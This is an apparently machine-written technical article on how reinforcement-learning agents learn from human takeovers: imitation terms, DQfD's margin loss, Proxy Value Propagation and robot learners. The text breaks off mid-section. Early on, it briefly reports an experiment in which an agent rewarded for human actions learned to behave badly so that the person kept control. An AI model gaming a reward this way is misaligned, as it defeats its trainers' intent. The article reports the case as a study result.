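# Human takeovers in reinforcement learning: demonstrations to imitate or off-policy experience

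## What a takeover records and why the learner must choose how to use it

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When the agent is a robot arm or a simulated car, a person often watches the training and takes control for a few seconds when the agent gets into trouble. Such a *takeover* leaves the training algorithm with a record in which some actions are the agent's and some are the person's. The algorithm can treat the person's actions as demonstrations to copy, or it can treat them as more experience of how the world responds and apply the same update it uses for the agent's own actions.

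A robot arm is learning to push a peg into a hole, and ten times a second it picks a small movement of its gripper. After eight seconds of working alone, it is stuck pressing the peg against the rim of the hole. The person supervising it takes over with a space mouse, a desktop knob that steers the gripper, and spends three seconds lifting the peg, shifting it sideways and straightening it. Then the person lets go, the robot resumes, and four seconds later the peg is in. The timings are invented, but the set-up is ordinary. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) train a real arm on peg insertion this way. Their operator steps in when the current motion looks likely to cause failure or damage, and releases control once the robot is back in a state it can recover from.

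The episode has 150 steps, and the log records a *transition* for each one: the state, the action the robot executed, the reward, and the next state. Most systems also log who acted, and a few log the action the agent proposed while the person was in control.

| Step | State | Executed action | Reward | Who acted | Overridden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | peg against the rim | press down | 0 | agent | – |
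| 80 | peg against the rim | lift | 0 | person | press down |
| 109 | peg upright over the hole | lower slightly | 0 | person | press down |
| 110 | peg at the mouth of the hole | press down | 0 | agent | – |
| 149 | peg almost home | press down | 1 | agent | – |

Each step's next state is the state of the following step. Steps 80 to 109 are the *human segment*, and the boundaries on either side are *handovers*.

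Systems differ in what they do with the "who acted" column. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tags every transition with its source and uses the tag to decide where to store the transition. The updates in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) don't need this tag.

The agent never performs the *overridden action* in the last column, so the reward and next state it would have produced are unknown. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, store this action at every step of a takeover. They considered giving each human action a reward of +1 and each overridden action a reward of −1, but the −1 could not be used because a standard value update needs a next state. With only the +1, the agent could get the most reward by behaving badly enough to keep the person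 in control, and in a preliminary experiment it failed to learn the task.

### Values, policies and copying

Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models this kind of problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r$ for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state $s'$. "Markov" means that this rule depends only on the current state and action, so the probabilities are the same whether the human or the agent chose the action. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

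The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the return from the person's first action, at step 80, is $0.99^{69}$, or about 0.50, because the only reward arrives 69 steps later. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$, also called the *critic*, is a learned estimate of the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy.

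A critic could wait until each episode ends and learn from the return that actually came. Most methods *bootstrap* instead: they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. The target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

and the *temporal-difference loss*, or TD loss, is the squared gap $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$. Suppose the critic values the person's lift at 0.40 and the best guess for what follows it at 0.60. The target is then $0 + 0.99 \times 0.60 = 0.594$, and the update raises the value of the lift. (Q-learning, the classic version for short lists of actions, puts the highest-valued next action in the target in place of one drawn from the policy.)

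The next action $a'$ in this formula comes from the agent's policy, while $a$ comes from the log. Anyone may have chosen $a$. This is what makes *off-policy learning* possible, meaning learning about one policy from actions that another one chose. In training with takeovers the log comes from a mixture, which Peng and colleagues and several others write roughly as

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = (1-g)\,\pi(a \mid s) + g\,\pi_H(a \mid s),$$

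where $\pi_H$ is the person's way of acting and $g$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise.

An agent with only a few possible actions can score them all and take the best. A gripper can move in infinitely many ways, so robot learners usually add a second network, the *actor*, which outputs an action directly. Training adjusts the actor so that the critic scores its outputs highly. Both networks learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions. The algorithm draws random batches from this buffer, so it can keep training on three seconds of human steering for hours.

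*Behaviour cloning* uses no critic. It is supervised learning that trains the policy to reproduce the person's action $a_H$ in each state where the person acted, for instance by minimising $\lVert \pi(s) - a_H \rVert^2$. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source robotics library, notes the practical advantages that nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky exploring.

### One loss, with a weight on imitation

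Most ways of learning from takeovers fit a single template:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{TD}}(\text{all transitions}) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{im}}(\text{human transitions}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent is trained to imitate the person's actions. A positive $\lambda$ gives the *demonstration treatment*. If the agent has a separate actor, the imitation term is normally added to the actor's loss, alongside the usual term that rewards actions the critic scores highly, and the critic's loss is unchanged. In methods such as deep Q-learning from demonstrations, where one network both scores and selects actions, the imitation term applies directly to the Q-function.

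In a current example from Iavorskaia and colleagues, the critics learn from every transition, and the actor's loss adds a cloning term that covers only the human segments and 20 demonstrations recorded beforehand. The actor learns a correction to a fixed, pretrained policy, so it copies the difference between the person's action and that policy's action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of cloning term with $\lambda$ fixed at about 0.1.

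Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives the *same-update treatment*, in which the loss has no term for imitating the person. Lin and colleagues use this treatment, as does HIL-SERL, the widely used robot system they build on.

That doesn't quite treat human and agent data equally, because sampling matters too. Iavorskaia and colleagues draw half of each batch from a buffer that holds only human-controlled data and half from a buffer that holds everything from online training, so that rare corrections are still sampled often. If the peg episode were the only data, human steps would make up 20% of the log and 60% of each batch. HIL-SERL and its descendants sample in a similar way, so even at $\lambda = 0$ the person's steps are oversampled.

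The choice of $\lambda$ matters so much because a human transition carries two separate pieces of information, and each loss uses only one. The transition records the next state and reward that followed a movement in a given state. It also records that a person looking at a stuck robot chose that movement over all the others. The TD loss uses only the outcome, so it would be the same if the movement had been chosen at random. Neither the reward nor the next state appears in the cloning loss, which uses only the person's choice.

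In the peg episode, the cloning loss changes the policy at the first update, while the TD loss takes longer to have a useful effect. Early in training, the critic's estimates are close to zero everywhere, so the target for the person's lift is also close to zero, and the TD loss provides almost no learning signal until the reward at step 149 has propagated back to the lift. But if the person began by shifting the peg the wrong way, cloning would copy that move as faithfully as the rest, while a critic with enough data would learn to value it less than the better move.

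Wang and Wang describe the same tension. The buffer mixes transitions close to the current policy with corrections that may be far from it. Cloning the corrections is stable but conservative, while learning from them through TD updates is slow. In their simulated peg task, HIL-SERL took about 3.2 hours to reach 100% success, while their learner, which imitates selected actions, reached 99% in about 20 minutes. The difference can't be attributed to imitation alone, because their learner also uses whole-episode returns instead of bootstrapping and outputs actions in multi-step chunks, and they had not yet run the tests that would separate the effects of these changes.

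Dropping the TD loss from the template instead leaves pure imitation. The standard example is *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018). Its predecessor, DAgger, collected a human expert's actions in states that the learner had reached, but made a weighted random choice at every step between executing the expert's action and the learner's. Kelly and colleagues argued that people steer badly when control switches like this, because the vehicle seems to lag behind their steering. They let the expert decide when to take over and keep full control until handing back. Only the expert's state–action pairs enter the dataset, and supervised learning retrains the policy as the dataset grows. On a simulated road full of parked cars, the policy improved faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain behavioral cloning.

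In the peg example, HG-DAgger would keep 30 of the 150 steps. It would discard the eight seconds of failure and the four seconds in which the robot finished the task. It needs no reward, but it cannot detect a bad correction. Recent robotics papers mostly use it as a baseline. In *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid manipulation, the HG-DAgger baseline counts every human action during a takeover as a positive example.

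### Why a takeover is not a short demonstration

Human takeover segments differ from full demonstrations, although many systems store both in one buffer. In a full demonstration, the person controls the agent from a normal starting position until it succeeds. A takeover starts from whatever state the agent has reached, which is usually a bad one.

Takeovers are useful mainly because they supply human actions in states that no demonstration covers. A cloned policy's small errors carry it into these states, where it makes larger ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when eight participants took over from a simulated robot they were supervising on three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress had flattened or reversed over the preceding steps. People were reacting more to a stall, much as in the peg episode, than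 to any single mistake.

Human segments over-represent stalls, so imitating them can distort a policy. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large pretrained robot policy on three two-armed tasks. On two of them, imitating an equal mix of demonstrations and takeovers did worse than imitating demonstrations alone, which they attribute to training too heavily on takeover states. Each result is based on 50 trials, and on one of the two tasks the demonstrations-only policy succeeded just 12% of the time, so its success rate could not have dropped much. The results suggest that the mixing ratio matters and that an even split included too many takeovers here.

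A takeover also usually stops short of the goal, so the person can't take full credit for a success as they could in a demonstration. If the peg goes in, part of the credit belongs to the person who straightened it and part to the robot that pushed it in, but none to the pressing at step 79 that made the takeover necessary. Fang and colleagues point out that labelling every step of such an episode a success would reinforce the mistakes that led to the intervention. The person's actions may also be worse than those in a demonstration. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people acted less efficiently during takeovers than in full demonstrations.

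Finally, a demonstration set has a fixed size, whereas humans take over less as the agent improves. Kelly and colleagues collected 2,000 human labels in each round of training except the last, when the car got into trouble too rarely to supply that many. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that takeovers were long at first and then shortened, until the share of human-controlled steps reached zero. The human data collected by then can still be plentiful. Lin and colleagues measured human intervention rates of about 40% and 52% when they ran HIL-SERL on two insertion tasks.

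With a fixed $\lambda$, the imitation term's influence doesn't weaken as new takeovers become rare, because the term is typically an average over the human transitions in the buffer. Late in training, it still pulls a good policy towards corrections that a person made when the policy was much worse.

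## Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, term by term

*Deep Q-learning from demonstrations*, or DQfD, adds an imitation term directly to a Q-function. In *Learning from Demonstrations for Real World Reinforcement Learning*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) tested it on Atari games, using recordings of a person playing. The study has no takeovers, because the person plays whole games before the agent starts. It is still a good place to begin because the loss has every part of the template above, and because Hester and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on the human data would go wrong without the imitation term.

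The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that receives the last four frames of the game and outputs one value for each of 18 joystick actions. It plays the highest-valued action, except that 1% of the time it picks at random. Training starts with *pre-training*, in which the network makes 750,000 updates on the person's transitions alone, without playing. Then the agent plays, adds its own transitions to the replay buffer, and learns from batches that mix both kinds. The agent's new transitions eventually overwrite its old ones, but the person's transitions stay in the buffer permanently.

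The loss has four terms:

$$J = \underbrace{J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n}_{\text{value losses}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2 J_E}_{\text{imitation}} + \underbrace{\lambda_3 J_{L2}}_{\text{weight penalty}}.$$

The first two terms are one-step and ten-step TD losses. $J_E$ is the imitation term, and $J_{L2}$ penalises large network weights to make the network less likely to memorise a small set of recordings. The published weights are $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_3 = 10^{-5}$. On the agent's own transitions, $\lambda_2$ is 0, because the imitation term would otherwise train the network to favour whatever action the agent had taken.

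### The two value losses

The one-step loss is the TD loss from the previous section with a correction called double Q-learning:

$$J_{DQ}(Q) = \big(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^{\max}; \theta') - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2, \qquad a^{\max} = \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights and $\theta'$ for an older copy, which the algorithm refreshes every 10,000 steps. The current network picks the best next action, and the older copy estimates that action's value. If one network did both, it would tend to pick an action whose value it overestimated and then use that overestimate in the target.

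The ten-step loss $J_n$ has the same squared form, but its target adds up ten recorded rewards before it bootstraps:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+9} + \max_a \gamma^{10} Q(s_{t+10}, a).$$

Suppose the player picks up a key 40 steps from now. With the one-step loss alone, the key's value has to pass back through 40 separate estimates, compared with about four using ten-step targets. This helps when the dataset is small and rewards are few. However, a ten-step target reflects what the player actually did over those ten steps, so if the player wandered about for six of them, the delay lowers the target for the first action.

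### The margin loss

The imitation term is a *margin loss*:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E).$$

The margin $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for the person's action, $a_E$, and 0.8 for every other action. To compute the loss, the algorithm adds the margin to each action's value, takes the highest total, and subtracts the value of the person's action.

Take a state with three actions, which the network values at 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and suppose the person chose the second.

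| Action | Value | Value plus margin | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.2 | 2.0 | value falls |
| second (the person's) | 0.9 | 0.9 | value rises |
| third | 0.5 | 1.3 | none |

The highest total is 2.0, so the loss is $2.0 - 0.9 = 1.1$. Its gradient is +1 for the first action, −1 for the second and 0 for the third. An update therefore lowers the first value and raises the second by equal amounts. The third does not change because the maximum selects only the highest total, even though the third action, at 1.3, also breaks the margin.

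If the three values could move independently, the loss would reach zero once the first fell to 0.65 and the second rose to 1.45. The third would stay at 0.5 because that is already more than 0.8 below 1.45. In a real network, all the values share weights, so an update also changes the third action's value and the values in similar states.

The TD losses act on the same transition and pull the value of the person's action back towards its bootstrapped target. If that target stays at 0.9, the value can't settle at 1.45. All the losses can be satisfied only if the values of the other two actions drop to 0.1 or lower. So over many updates, most of the lasting change is in the values of the actions the person did not take, and the margin loss pushes these down even if one of those actions really was worth 1.2.

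Whether a margin of 0.8 is large depends on the size of the game's rewards. In an early version of DQfD with the same margin, Hester and colleagues divided each reward by the largest one seen so far, so no single reward could exceed 1. On every recorded step, the loss therefore pushes the demonstrated action's value above the others by at least 80% of the largest reward seen so far. The true gap must be tiny on many steps, since moving left a fraction of a second later often makes no difference. Even a perfect player's recordings would therefore distort the value estimates, although the highest-valued action would still be the right one.

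### Values that no one has tested

Hester and colleagues thought the margin loss was necessary during pre-training because the recordings usually contain only one action per state. The network still outputs values for all 18 actions, and the paper calls the values of the 17 untried actions "ungrounded" because no data tie them to anything that happened. These values come from the network's random starting weights and from whatever it has learned about other states.

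Bootstrapping spreads these values to earlier states. Suppose the person pressed "up" in some state, and the network gives that action a value of 0.3. By accident, it gives 0.7 to "fire", which the person never pressed there. The one-step target for the preceding state uses the highest value, so it becomes $0.99 \times 0.7 = 0.693$ when it should be $0.99 \times 0.3 = 0.297$. The error then enters the target of the state before that, and continues back through the recording. Double Q-learning reduces the tendency to overestimate, but it can't correct for the missing data, because neither copy of the network has been trained on what "fire" does in that state.

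An agent that is playing can correct such a mistake: it presses "fire", gets no reward, and lowers its estimate of that action's value. The agent does not play during pre-training, so the mistake can persist through all 750,000 updates.

The margin loss pushes the values of the untried actions below the value of the person's action. Once "up" has the highest value in that state, the target for the preceding state is 0.297 again. In effect, bootstrapping now follows the person's path, for which there are data. Hester and colleagues describe this as grounding the unseen actions to "reasonable values", which is a little generous, because the recordings contain no evidence about what "fire" is worth. The loss puts its value clearly below that of the person's action, which is a sensible guess if the person plays well.

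The TD losses are also needed, because the margin loss only ranks the actions within a state and doesn't relate the values in one state to those in the next. A network trained on the margin loss alone could imitate the demonstrator, but its outputs wouldn't estimate future reward, so they wouldn't give reinforcement learning a sound starting point.

### Where the margin loss came from

DQfD's margin loss comes from Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*. They began with a strict constraint, which says that in each state the expert visited, the expert's action must beat every other action by a margin:

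$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(s,a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E) \le 0.$$

If an expert is imperfect, an optimal Q-function would break the constraint. So they allowed each expert state a violation $\xi \ge 0$ and added the average violation, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the quantity the algorithm minimises. The smallest violation possible for a given Q-function equals the left-hand side of the constraint, so the constraint becomes the loss $J_E$. They set both the margin and the weight to 1.

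A year earlier Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, had used nearly the same term. Theirs is a hinge loss,

$$\max\Big\{0,\; 1 - \big(Q(s,a_E) - \max_{a \neq a_E} Q(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

which is $J_E$ with a margin of 1, written differently. The two methods differ in the value loss. Kim and colleagues estimated the value of the current policy, improved the policy, and repeated. Piot and colleagues objected that the current policy may be nothing like the expert's, so the value loss and the margin can pull in different directions. They aimed at the optimal Q-function directly, and with a near-optimal expert they expected the two terms to agree. Q-learning also aims at the optimal Q-function, so DQfD follows them on this.

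These two papers already base the weight of the margin on the expert's skill. Kim and colleagues gave the expert term a weight of 1 when the expert was optimal and 0.01 otherwise, which they could do because they had programmed the expert. In a simulated task of braking and accelerating to a target speed, their expert acted at random half the time. With 100 such demonstrations, supervised copying did badly, while their method and reinforcement learning without the expert term both did well. Piot and colleagues allowed for imperfect experts in the mathematics, but the experts in their experiments were optimal policies that they had computed exactly. Neither set of experiments shows how a weight of 1, which DQfD uses throughout training, affects learning when the expert is poor.

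DQfD also uses the human data in both the value losses and the margin loss, because the person's transitions include rewards and next states. The expert data of Piot and colleagues contained only states and actions, and they computed the value loss on separate transitions from a random policy.

### How often the batches contain human data

The strength of the imitation depends on how often human transitions are sampled as well as on the loss weights, since the margin loss acts only when a batch contains human transitions. DQfD draws batches by *prioritised replay*, which picks transitions more often if the network currently predicts them badly. A transition's priority is the size of its TD error plus a bonus of 1.0 for human transitions or 0.001 for the agent's, and its chance of selection is proportional to that priority raised to the power 0.4.

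The bonus therefore favors human data most when the TD error is small. With a TD error of 2, a human transition is about 1.2 times as likely to enter a batch as an agent transition with the same error. With an error of 0.1 it is 2.6 times as likely, and with zero error it is 16 times as likely. The bonus mostly keeps the algorithm sampling human transitions whose value it already predicts well, but on which the margin loss may still be above zero.

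The early version took 10% of every batch from the recordings. Hester and colleagues found that a smaller share sped up learning on Freeway, a game that DQN learns quickly without help. In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) criticised any constant share because it lets poor human actions keep harming learning. They reduced the share over training, for example linearly to zero at an episode fixed in advance.

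### The Atari results

One person played 42 Atari games, each between three and twelve times. The demonstrations ranged from 5,574 transitions for Road Runner to 75,472 for Q-bert, whereas DQN learned from more than 50 million frames. The baseline was a strong DQN with the same double Q-learning and prioritised replay but no human data. Over the first million steps of play, DQfD scored higher on 41 of the 42 games, and the baseline took 83 million steps on average to catch up. Later agents have passed these scores.

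The advantage is much less clear by the end of training. The paper reports each method's mean score over its best three million steps, and by that measure DQfD leads on 20 games and the baseline on 22. Many of the gaps are small. The large gains come in games where random exploration seldom or never finds a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must go down ladders, cross a platform, jump over a monster and climb again to reach the first key. DQfD averaged 4,638 points there and the baseline 0.1, though the human demonstrator's worst game scored 32,300. On Private Eye, DQfD scored 42,457 and the baseline 154, but pure imitation did slightly better than DQfD, at 43,048.

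Hester and colleagues also report that DQfD beat the person's best score on 14 of the 42 games, so the imitation term doesn't cap the agent at human level. This result is weak evidence that demonstrations help, because the baseline also beat the person on most of those 14 games. Going by the best-stretch scores, Hero and James Bond were the only games where DQfD beat the person's best score and the baseline fell short of it.

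*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) criticises methods of this type for assuming near-optimal demonstrations, but the Atari study has some evidence that DQfD can tolerate weaker ones. In a toy game of catching a falling ball, Hester and colleagues replaced 10% of the demonstrated actions with random ones, and DQfD's performance fell much less than that of pure imitation. In Pong, their player never won a game, yet the early version of DQfD stayed ahead of plain double DQN for the first 58 of 200 rounds of training. In the final version, however, DQfD's best Pong score is lower, at 10.7 against 16.7.

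Demonstrations did clearer harm in a later study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which combined DQfD with a reward learned from comparisons between short clips. Demonstrations helped greatly on four of nine games, including Montezuma's Revenge, but hurt performance on Enduro, a driving game. Ibarz and colleagues attributed this to a relatively weak expert. The scores in the original DQfD study fit that explanation, since its player scored at most 803 on Enduro, while the baseline reached 2,200 and DQfD 1,930. Weak demonstrations seem to help early in training and hurt later, at least when $\lambda_2$ is fixed.

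### Taking the imitation term away

Removing the margin loss tests the argument about untested values most directly. On Montezuma's Revenge and Q-bert, the agent without it started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss lowered initial scores nearly as much. On Private Eye in the early version, an agent pre-trained without the margin loss never recovered.

These results support the argument for agents that pre-train on the human data. The agent without a margin loss still did so, and untested values do the most harm at that stage. A learner that skipped pre-training and put the human data in its buffer while it played would have a better chance of finding its errors. Two earlier methods work this way, and they gave quite different results.

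*BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2016) used *Replay Buffer Spiking* to train a chatbot that books cinema tickets. The chatbot gained 40 points for a booking and lost 10 for a failure and 1 for each turn. A Q-learner exploring at random never made a booking in thousands of conversations. So before training, Lipton and colleagues filled the replay buffer with 100 conversations from a simple rule-based program that succeeded 18.3% of the time. Training used no imitation term. None of the agents worked without the added conversations, but with them a standard DQN succeeded 27% of the time and the paper's own variant, which has a better exploration method, about 50%.

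Copying the program would have made little sense here, since it failed four times out of five. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the conversations helped by revealing that a large reward existed. They found that even one successful conversation could be enough to start learning, and that adding more did not reliably improve the result.

*Human Experience Replay* did much worse. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) recorded 1.2 million frames of a person playing Montezuma's Revenge, about five and a half hours. Every batch contained 16 human and 16 agent transitions, and both kinds got the ordinary Q-learning update. The agent scored 218 points, while an agent pressing buttons at random scored 177. Hosu and Rebedea blamed the game's sparse rewards, which left too few rewarding transitions even in the human data. Their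 other method started the agent from points the person had reached, and it scored 379.

For the same game, Hester and colleagues had 17,949 human transitions, or about 72,000 frames at four frames per action. That is roughly a seventeenth as much human play, and their agent scored over 4,600. The margin loss may not explain the whole difference, because Hosu and Rebedea used an older form of DQN without ten-step returns, trained it for only 15 million frames, and tested it from different starting points.

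Hester and colleagues therefore ran both methods again with their own recordings, prioritised replay and ten-step returns. They also tested a third method, ADET, from Lakshminarayanan, Ozair and Bengio (2016), which has an imitation term but uses *cross-entropy* instead of a margin. This loss converts the values into probabilities and penalises the network for giving the person's action a low probability. DQfD outperformed all three on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-bert. ADET did much better than the two methods without an imitation term.

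This comparison is the study's best evidence that imitation matters, because the methods used the same human data and mostly the same algorithm. It covers only two games, though, and neither Replay Buffer Spiking nor Human Experience Replay includes pre-training, so pre-training could explain part of DQfD's lead. The failure on these games also doesn't mean that the same update can't work on human data, since robot systems such as HIL-SERL later succeeded without an imitation term.

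The gap between DQfD and ADET probably comes from how the two losses behave once the agent already prefers the person's action. Suppose the three values in the earlier example have settled at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The margin loss is now zero, so only the TD losses can still change the values. Under cross-entropy, the person's action has a probability of only 53%, so the loss keeps pushing that value up and the other two down, and the push never quite reaches zero. Hester and colleagues likewise say that cross-entropy combined badly with Q-learning because it drives the values as far apart as possible, while the TD losses train them to match future rewards.

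### From whole games to takeovers

The margin loss is computed one state at a time, so it would apply to a three-second human segment exactly as it does to a whole game. The case for it changes, though, when the person takes over from an agent that is already acting. In the peg episode, the robot had been pressing against the rim for some time before the person lifted the peg, and those failed presses are in the buffer with zero rewards. The value of pressing there is now grounded in data, so the agent can learn from the TD loss alone that pressing is a poor choice. When the person lets go, the robot will also try other actions it overvalues. The case for the margin loss is therefore strongest before the agent has acted at all, and should weaken as the agent gathers experience around the states where people step in.

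DQfD's recordings can't show how well its loss terms would work with human takeovers. The person made the recordings before the agent existed, so they lack the states that the agent's own mistakes lead to. Each recorded game also has a single player from start to finish, so a ten-step target never has to combine the person's actions with the agent's, as it would near a handover.

In *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018) studied a setting closer to human takeover. Their agent asks an expert what to do when its value estimates for the current state are unusually uncertain compared with those for recent states. The margin loss then applies to the expert's answer. On four tasks, the agent learned faster than it did from the same amount of demonstration collected in advance. This suggests the loss works well on human actions from states the learner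 has reached by itself. But the expert supplies single actions when asked, whereas in a takeover the person decides when to step in and stays in control for a while.

DQfD is also difficult to move onto a robot because its margin loss needs a list of actions to compare, and a gripper's actions are continuous. Hester and colleagues expected that with continuous actions this classification loss would become a regression loss, such as the squared-distance cloning loss.

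## Imitation terms built for takeovers

The simplest way to adapt DQfD to takeovers is to keep its loss and change the data. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a simulated airport, where five drones have to intercept an intruder. Each drone can only turn one way or the other, so the margin loss has only one other action to push below the human's choice. Eleven people steered the drones through whole episodes or watched a trained agent fly them and corrected it. New agents then learned with DQfD's losses and its 0.8 margin, but without pre-training. An agent given 500 corrected episodes reached an 80% success rate within 1,000 episodes of practice, whereas an agent with no recordings needed at least 3,500.

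A trained agent did much of the flying in the corrected episodes, but the corrections themselves seem to have helped, because 500 episodes of that agent flying alone helped significantly less. The corrected episodes were a favourable sample, though, because Islam and colleagues kept only those that the drones won.

DQfD's loss does not use the overridden action. When the person lifts the peg at step 80, the log shows that the policy chose to press down and that the person overrode it. The margin loss may still lower the value of pressing if that is the highest-valued alternative at the time, but not because the person rejected it.

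### Labelling the overridden action

*Proxy Value Propagation*, or PVP, uses both actions. Peng and colleagues keep one buffer for the steps the person controlled and another for the agent's own steps. On every human step, they fit the Q-function to +1 for the person's action $a_H$ and to −1 for the overridden action $a_O$:

$$J_{PV} = \big(Q(s,a_H) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_O) + 1\big)^2.$$

They add a TD loss with the reward left out, which covers the executed actions in both buffers:

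$$J_{TD} = \big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-function.

In the peg episode, the lift at step 80 gets the label +1 and the press the robot proposed gets −1. The lift also has a TD target of about 0.99, because the next state contains another human action labelled +1. So the two losses nearly agree within a human segment. The overridden press has no TD target because the robot never carried it out.

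Most states have no labels, and the TD loss spreads the labelled values to them. An agent action that leads into a state where the person has acted gets a target of about 0.99. Ten steps further back, the target is about 0.90. Without rewards, the TD loss alone would be zero if every value were zero, so all the information about what to do comes from the labels. An agent that maximises these values copies the person in states like those in the human segments, and elsewhere it moves towards such states. Even the press at step 79 gets credit, because it leads straight into the takeover. But a long takeover doesn't accumulate value as it did in the failed trial with a +1 reward, because neither loss pushes any value above 1.

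DQfD applies its margin loss to estimates of true returns, and the loss stops once the person's action is valued at least 0.8 above every other action. PVP's labels are fixed targets, so they pull a value back whenever it moves away from ±1 in either direction. They also cover only two actions per state, and the network has to generalise to the rest. Most importantly, a PVP value is not an estimate of reward. If the person lifts the peg and then misses the hole, neither of PVP's losses includes a reward that would show the correction failed.

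Expanding the squares shows what the fixed targets add:

$$J_{PV} = 2\big(Q(s,a_O) - Q(s,a_H)\big) + Q(s,a_H)^2 + Q(s,a_O)^2 + 2.$$

The first term widens the gap between the two actions, like the term in *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a method for learning from fixed datasets. Without the squares, the gap could grow without limit. Peng and colleagues think this matters because the unbounded version keeps strengthening any extreme action a person takes. They compared PVP with HACO, an earlier method from their group that has no such bound, using three control devices in a driving simulator. With a gamepad, people tended to push the stick to its limits, and HACO's agent never reached its destination, while PVP's did 92% of the time. With a steering wheel, HACO's agent succeeded 36% of the time and PVP's 81%.

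### How well PVP works, and on how many runs

The main test used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. A person supervised the car with a keyboard for about 40,000 steps, a little over an hour of driving, and the agent then drove alone on 50 new scenes. Intervention-weighted regression (IWR) is a form of cloning that gives extra weight to takeovers.

| Method | Human-controlled steps | All training steps | Success rate |
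|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 0.857 |
| PVP with environment reward | 12,800 | 40,000 | 0.755 |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 0.465 |
| PVP without TD loss | 13,500 | 40,500 | 0.220 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 0.139 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 0.045 |

TD3, the actor–critic algorithm that PVP modifies, succeeded 70% of the time after training for a million steps with the true reward. It crashed about 1,740 times during training, compared with 77 for PVP.

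The large drop without the TD loss makes sense because the person controlled only about a third of the steps. In the remaining states, the actor would have been maximising values that no loss had trained. HG-DAgger's result is harder to interpret because cloning 30,000 steps of full human driving also succeeded only 7% of the time. This task seems hard for any form of pure cloning with so little data.

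Adding the true reward made PVP worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward doesn't match what human drivers want. A difference in scale may also explain it. MetaDrive gives about one point per metre of progress, so returns quickly far exceed 1. The TD loss then pulls the value of a human action towards the return, while the label pulls it back to 1.

In CARLA, another driving simulator, the person used a steering wheel for a run of 24,000 steps. PVP succeeded 73% of the time. Sampling the two buffers in proportion to their size, instead of half and half, cut this to 33%. The researchers had seen agents trained with unbalanced sampling forget how to pull away at the start of an episode, even after several demonstrations, because pulling away takes only a moment and so fills very little of the buffer. Discarding the agent's own steps also cut the success rate to 33%. Replacing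 the labels with the plain CQL term cut it to 27%, and adding the reward cut it to 47%.

An agent that chose its actions partly at random did worst, at 20%, even though the person supplied almost twice as many steps as in the standard run. The drivers reported that the car swerved too unpredictably for them to react. This failure has more to do with the human supervisor than with the loss, and would be easy to miss in a test with a programmed expert.

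In CARLA, IWR reached 60% and HG-DAgger 47%, so both forms of cloning beat PVP with unbalanced sampling. PVP's advantage over imitation is therefore much smaller in CARLA than in MetaDrive, and some of it comes from how PVP samples the data.

These experiments used real people, five students in all, which limited the number of repeats. The paper gives standard deviations for repeated runs but none in these comparisons for the ablations or the other takeover methods, so those appear to be single runs. Each score is from the best checkpoint. The amount of human data also varies between runs because the person decides when to step in. The run with unbalanced sampling had 2,800 human steps, and the standard run had 6,600. The gap between 0.857 and 0.220 is probably too large to be due to chance in a single session, but the gap between 0.857 and 0.755 could be.

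### Moving the imitation term to the actor

PVP can handle continuous actions because it labels two points and doesn't have to rank a list. Most robot learners that imitate takeovers keep the true reward in the critic and add a cloning term to the actor's usual loss of $-Q$:

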